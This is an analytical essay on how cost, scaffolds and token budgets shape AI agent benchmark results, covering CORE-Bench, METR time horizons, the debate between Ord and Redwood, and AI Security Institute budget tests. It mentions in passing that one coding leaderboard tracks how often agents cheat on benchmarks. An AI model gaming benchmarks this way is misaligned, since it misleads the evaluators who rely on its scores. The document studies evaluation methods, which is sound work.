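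CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code from a published scientific paper and asks it to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In late November 2025, HAL reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 42.2% on the benchmark's 45 tasks, below the older Opus 4.1's 51.1%. Both used CORE-Agent, the Princeton group's own scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the group that Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. Kapoor confirmed this in a 3 December post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives results for both models with both scaffolds.

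| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% for $412 | 42.2% for $332 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% for $169 | 77.8% for $87 |

The best result rose from 51.1% for $412 to 77.8% for $87, but the new model alone doesn't explain the improvement. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 lost four tasks with the CORE-Agent scaffold and gained 16 with Claude Code. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code likewise lost four tasks with Opus 4.1 and gained 16 with Opus 4.5. Each figure comes from one run, so the losses are small enough to be chance, but the gains are not. The gains depended on having the new model and the new scaffold together, so they can't be meaningfully divided between the two.

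Lower token prices also contributed to the fall in cost. HAL's page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.1. At the older model's prices, the $87 run would have cost about $261. The lower prices therefore cut the cost by a factor of three, and using fewer tokens cut it by a further factor of about 1.6. These figures exclude discounts for text that a model has recently processed, so the actual bills may have been lower.

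Each point on the frontier shows how a model performed with one scaffold, and the model may do better with another. For about a week, HAL's figures made Opus 4.5 look worse than its predecessor. Anyone who used those figures to buy the most accurate agent would have chosen one that cost nearly five times as much as Opus 4.5 with a better scaffold and performed much worse.

Faulty grading also made Opus 4.5 look worse than it was. CORE-Bench's developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, so the scorer rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The group checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted them on eight affected tasks and dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer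 online. This left two failures in 44 tasks, a score of 95.5%.

Such errors had been hard to notice when the best agents scored around 20%. Stronger agents ran into them more often, partly because these agents found correct methods that the developers had not anticipated. Faulty grading can therefore narrow the accuracy gaps between agents at the top of a frontier. The 95.5% isn't directly comparable with the other scores on the leaderboard because HAL lists a hand-checked score only for this agent.

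Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may limit stronger models. The earlier Sonnet 4 also did better with Claude Code, scoring 47% against 33% with CORE-Agent, so tuning of the 4.5 models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. HAL's design relied on researchers being able to compare models fairly by swapping them into a standard scaffold. Kapoor now doubts that this works, and wants AI companies to disclose which scaffold they used whenever they publish a score.

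### Measuring reliability

The group has since paused adding new models to HAL while it works on reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench tasks with verified answers. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA.

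Part of this gap comes from how the researchers define reliability. One of their 12 measures scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time is more capable but less consistent, so agents can become much more useful while progressing slowly on this measure. The tests also used only one scaffold per benchmark.

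In the reliability tests, Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents often use very different amounts of tokens and computation on repeated runs of the same task. The scores on the group's tracker imply that measures such as cost, time and number of calls typically vary by roughly 20% to 40% around their average. Much of this variation averages out over a whole benchmark, but a customer with a single task could pay noticeably more or less than the cost shown on the leaderboard.

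### Cost reporting by late 2026

Several other leaderboards now plot performance against cost. Arena (2026) ranks 49 models on tasks its users bring. Its score, "net improvement", draws on signals such as task completion and how well a model follows direction. On 13 August 2026, its frontier had nine entries, ranging from GPT-5.6 Luna (+4.28% for $0.04 per task) to Claude Opus 5 at high effort (+12.19% for $1.78). Opus 5 at maximum effort cost $3.31 per task and scored slightly lower, at +11.95%.

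Arena's frontier is easier to reach than HAL's because it doesn't count mixtures of models. If it did, only about four of its nine entries would remain. Arena also reports the median cost of a task, which would barely change if a small share of tasks became extremely expensive.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* averages three attempts per task and, unlike HAL, includes discounts for recently processed text in its cost figure. That figure leaves out infrastructure, engineering and human supervision, and it doesn't reflect the subscription plans many people use for these agents. The leaderboard also reports tokens, running time and how often agents cheat. A leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company, lists costs beside several measures of success on coding work. On the strict measure, GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort both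 score 14.3%, but GPT-5.6 Sol costs $3.84 per checkpoint, the unit of work the benchmark scores, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.99.

### Cost per successful task

A buyer could reduce an agent's accuracy and cost to one number by dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate. An agent with success rate *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed, so if each attempt costs *c*, a success costs *c*/*p*. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks at $1 per attempt therefore costs $1.25 per success, while one that solves 50% at 10 cents per attempt costs 20 cents per success.

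This assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded is free, and that every task can eventually be solved by retrying. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, the formula gives a cost per success of 2*c*, but no number of retries will solve the other half.

Ranking agents by cost per success also discards most of the frontier. On a plot that starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, the agent with the lowest cost per success is the first one on the frontier, because the line to it from the origin is the steepest. The ranking therefore ignores the accuracy a buyer could gain by paying more. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, instead keeps the whole frontier and sets a minimum accuracy and a maximum cost to rule out agents that a buyer could not use or afford.

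Cost per success also leaves out what failures cost the user. On Online Mind2Web, Gemini 2.0 Flash with SeeAct scored 27% for about $5, or 6 cents per success, while GPT-5 with the same scaffold cost $1.35 per success. But Gemini fails 2.7 times for every success, compared with 1.4 times for GPT-5. GPT-5 is therefore the cheaper agent if each failure costs the user more than about 96 cents to notice and fix, which is perhaps two minutes of someone's time.

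## Is AI progress being bought with higher spending?

An agent that sets a benchmark record may have moved the accuracy–cost frontier, reaching a score that no earlier agent could have reached for the same money. Its developer may instead have spent more and moved along the existing frontier. Readers can't tell which happened from the score alone.

Suppose an old agent scores 50% at $1 per task and a new one scores 65% at $10. If the old agent would have scored 58% at $10, higher spending explains eight of the 15 points and the movement of the frontier explains seven. More generally, let *f*(*x*) be the old agent's score at a cost of *x* and *g*(*x*) the new agent's. The gain then splits into two parts:

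*g*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₀) = [*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₀)] + [*g*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₁)]

The first bracket is the accuracy the old agent would have gained from the larger budget. Calculating it requires running the old agent at that budget.

Some releases clearly improve the tradeoff between cost and accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of benchmarks at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of the saving comes from Sol's price per token, which is a fifth of Astra's, and the rest comes from using perhaps a quarter fewer tokens (0.15 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75). Because the saving is mostly a price cut, it matters more to buyers than to researchers.

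### What METR's time horizons leave out

The main dispute about spending concerns figures from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR times them. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The horizon has grown from a few seconds for GPT-2 to several hours for the best models of late 2025.

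These figures are meant to show the best a model can do, whatever the cost, so METR lets agents work until more tokens no longer help. Running an agent past that point doesn't harm the measurement, but the total spent then doesn't show how much the result required. METR may spend $50 on one model that needed only $5 and $50 on another that needed all of it.

METR has had reason not to worry that higher spending explains AI progress. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's Rein says that the limit for recent models was around eight million tokens per task. On the longer tasks, using that many tokens cost at most about a tenth as much as paying a suitable expert. Rein expects very long tasks to become expensive, and thinks METR will then need to measure a frontier of cost and success.

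### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether that point was already close. He proposed measuring an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% time horizon divided by that horizon. If horizons triple each year and the cost of reaching them also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less competitive with people on cost, even as they become able to complete longer tasks.

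METR could not supply the costs directly, so Ord worked from a chart on its page about GPT-5, which shows how several models' horizons grow as the budget for each task rises. Write *h*(*x*) for the horizon an agent reaches with a budget of *x*. Its hourly cost is then *x*/*h*(*x*). Ord marked two points on each curve:

- **The sweet spot** is where the hourly cost is lowest. There, a 1% increase in the budget lengthens the horizon by 1%. (Ord describes this as the point where diminishing marginal returns begin, but strictly they begin earlier. The sweet spot is where the average return peaks.)
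- **The saturation point** is where a 10% increase in the budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord chose this threshold to mark roughly where the plateau begins and acknowledged that it was somewhat arbitrary.

At their sweet spots, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Near their limits, the agents were much more expensive. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its final plateau began, GPT-5 cost about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. At both the sweet spots and the saturation points, models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour.

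Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that METR's trend came partly from an unsustainable increase in inference compute. If so, a forecast based on the trend would show when an ability first appears, but businesses would not find it worth buying until later.

Ord acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covered only a few models, and some of them submitted answers only when their budgets had nearly run out, which distorted the ends of their curves. Most importantly, METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, a particularly expensive model, so the true costs of o3 and GPT-5, which account for Ord's most alarming figures, could be several times lower.

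The analysis also compares cost with time horizon, but the question here is how cost changes over time. Ord's hourly costs near the models' limits are $350 for o3, which METR added to its results in April 2025, $13 for Grok 4, added in July, and $120 for GPT-5, added in August. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these costs don't suggest a steady rise.

In the discussion that followed, Ord accepted that a subset of METR's data could raise the question but not really answer it.

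### The cost ratio

An agent can cost more to run for two reasons. It may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or its computation may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human labour. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees with Ord, and a more detailed reply to him on Redwood's blog in 2026 tested his view against METR's public data.

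The reply calculates a cost ratio, the inference cost of an AI completing a task divided by the cost of a human completing it. For each model, it uses the tasks that the model completed and whose length was within about a quarter of the model's time horizon. For current frontier models, the median cost ratio on these tasks is about 3%, and it has not risen from one generation to the next.

A second test measures how the trend changes if a buyer refuses to pay more than a fixed share of the human cost. The reply estimates the chance that an agent completes a task of a given length and multiplies it by the chance that a completed task costs less than the limit. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task for which the product is at least 50%. A cap shortens this horizon at any given date but barely slows its growth. Since 2024, the horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending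 is unlimited or capped at as little as 1/32 of the human cost, which is $3.75 per hour of human work at Ord's rate of $120 an hour for an engineer.

Ord found such different costs because he divided the budget needed for long tasks by a model's shorter 50% horizon. For its chart, METR applies one budget limit to every task and counts any unfinished run as a failure. A model's horizon depends on its results across all the tasks, including successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so the model needs a budget large enough for those long tasks to reach its full horizon on the chart.

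Suppose an agent costs $2 for each hour of human work it replaces, and some of its successes are on four-hour tasks. The budget must be at least $8 per task. With an $8 budget and a 50% horizon of 1.6 hours, Ord's method gives $5 an hour, two and a half times the true figure. Real runs also vary in cost, and the budget has to cover unusually expensive ones. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. According to the reply, this method overstated the median hourly cost by nine to 64 times across the models examined.

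This objection is right, because a budget limit is the most a run may cost, and a customer pays only for the tokens the run uses. But the reply's own figures have several weaknesses.

The ratios are based only on successful runs, which are probably cheaper than average. At the 50% horizon, an agent fails about once for every success, so the cost of each completed task should include about one failed run. If a failed run cost the same as a successful one, a ratio of 3% would become 6%, and if it cost five times as much, the ratio would become 18%. Including failed runs raised the median ratios of o1-preview, o1 and o3 but did not produce an upward trend across models.

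The prices are also estimates. METR's data give only a total token count for most runs, so the reply multiplies that count by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice Anthropic's own, and overstating an older model's cost makes a rise in cost harder to detect. METR also used different scaffolds for different models, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results show that a scaffold can change costs several-fold.

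The human side of the ratio may be even less reliable. In a post for METR (2026) about the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's developers, passes on a colleague's warning that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured. If those estimates are too high, the newest models look both more capable and cheaper relative to people than they are. Time horizons also have wide error bars. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

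Ord's conclusion would hold only if these errors were large and had grown with each generation of models. Even a tenfold error would leave agents at 30% of the human cost. So on METR's tasks, most of the growth in time horizons does not seem to have come from higher spending relative to the cost of a person. This is weak evidence about tasks well beyond an agent's horizon, where extra spending may help very little.

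### Where people become the better buy

METR has since studied one such task. METR (2026) acknowledges that the time-horizon method does not fully specify a budget, which matters when agents are still improving at a cost similar to human labour. It proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

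The test problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then gave agents the contest's 78th record, from March 2026, and let them try to improve it. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Across all the runs, expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

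This fits Ord's picture of agents that level off while people keep making progress, but it also shows that the best agents are improving, since GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no progress with large budgets. It complicates the idea of inference cost too, because experiments on rented chips, rather than tokens, made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its scaffold ran more experiments than it needed, but doubts that a more economical one would have changed the horizons much.

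### How quickly expensive results become cheap

Another way to measure progress is to fix a score and track the cost of reaching it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) combined price data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI and found that this cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The paper estimates that better algorithms accounted for a factor of about three a year, based on open models only, whose prices depend less on their developers' market power, and after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

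Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold each year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The two findings are compatible because last year's best score becomes cheaper to reach, even though this year's best score costs more than last year's did at the time.

If agents' costs fall at the same rate, the delay that Ord predicted could be short. If we take o3's cost of $350 an hour at face value, a fall of five to ten times a year would bring it below the engineer's $120 in about six to eight months. The $350 matters to someone deciding what to buy today, but how fast it is falling matters more for forecasting next year's labour market.

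Tracking the price of reaching a fixed score also misses some progress. Tom Cunningham points out in a review of capability measures for METR (2026) that this price is finite only for models that can reach the score. New models often reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have achieved at any price, so a chart of falling prices has no earlier price to compare with theirs.

### Safety tests need large budgets

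In safety testing, a tight token budget can make a dangerous model look safe. If a model fails to break into a network with one million tokens but would succeed with 50 million, a test that stops at one million will miss that ability.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such limits matter. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets well above usual. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of its usual range to the study's limit.

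| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

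The gains varied greatly between models. The FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems. The gains on the two coding benchmarks were small partly because their budgets grew so little. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

The results on hacking are more worrying. The study also used earlier data from 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated 32-step cyberattack called The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

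Some of these gains come from retrying with a perfect checker, the method that raised HumanEval scores at little cost. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they weren't. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, which overstates the ability of a model that can't tell which of its answers to trust. Feedback is realistic for hacking, though, because an attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked.

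McFadyen and colleagues also gave old and new models the same budgets, which helps separate the effect of higher spending from movement of the frontier. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the study, and on four of them they also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. Since the older models had just as much to spend, a smaller budget can't explain their failures on the harder tasks.

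Testers sometimes have a good reason to cap tokens anyway. METR quotes the AI Security Institute as saying that, without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates in one set of tests were too high to calculate time horizons. A cap can help to rank models, but scores under a cap shouldn't be read as the most those models can do.

Kapoor and colleagues respond to the case for unlimited budgets by arguing that cost still matters in safety testing, because it indicates who could afford a dangerous capability. McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend reporting scores across the whole range of budgets, because high-budget results show what well-funded groups could do and low-budget results show what everyone else could do.

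The largest budgets in their study are fairly modest in dollars. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens, so 100 million tokens would cost about $800 if nearly all were input, and less with discounts for recently processed text. Many criminals could afford that. If prices keep falling as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found, a capability that costs $100,000 to use today would cost $1,000 to $4,000 in two years. Safety testers therefore have reason to look for capabilities that few people can yet afford.

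### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from ARC Prize that puts agents in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On ARC Prize's standard setup, it scored 70.3%, according to figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

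The model is the same in both cases, so the 30-point gap can't come from better training. It could come from a better scaffold, more spending or both. There is some evidence from the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that gap to the scaffold, or harness. EconoTimes (2026) adds that the lower score came from the maximum reasoning effort and the higher one from a lower effort setting. OpenAI therefore probably didn't get the better result just by having the model think for longer at each step, though an agent on a lower setting can still cost more if it takes more steps.

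ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the 62.7% run at $26,000. If the 99.9% run cost the same or less, the adapted scaffold improved the trade-off between accuracy and cost, much as Claude Code did for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. If it cost many times more, some of the gain may have come from higher spending, and measuring how much would require running the standard setup at the same cost as the 99.9% run.

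The two models' scores on the standard setup are easier to compare because both used the same scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and its input and output tokens cost 20% less. At the new prices, the tokens in the $26,000 run would have cost at most $21,000. If GPT-6.2 Astra used no more tokens than GPT-6 Astra did, its run also cost less.
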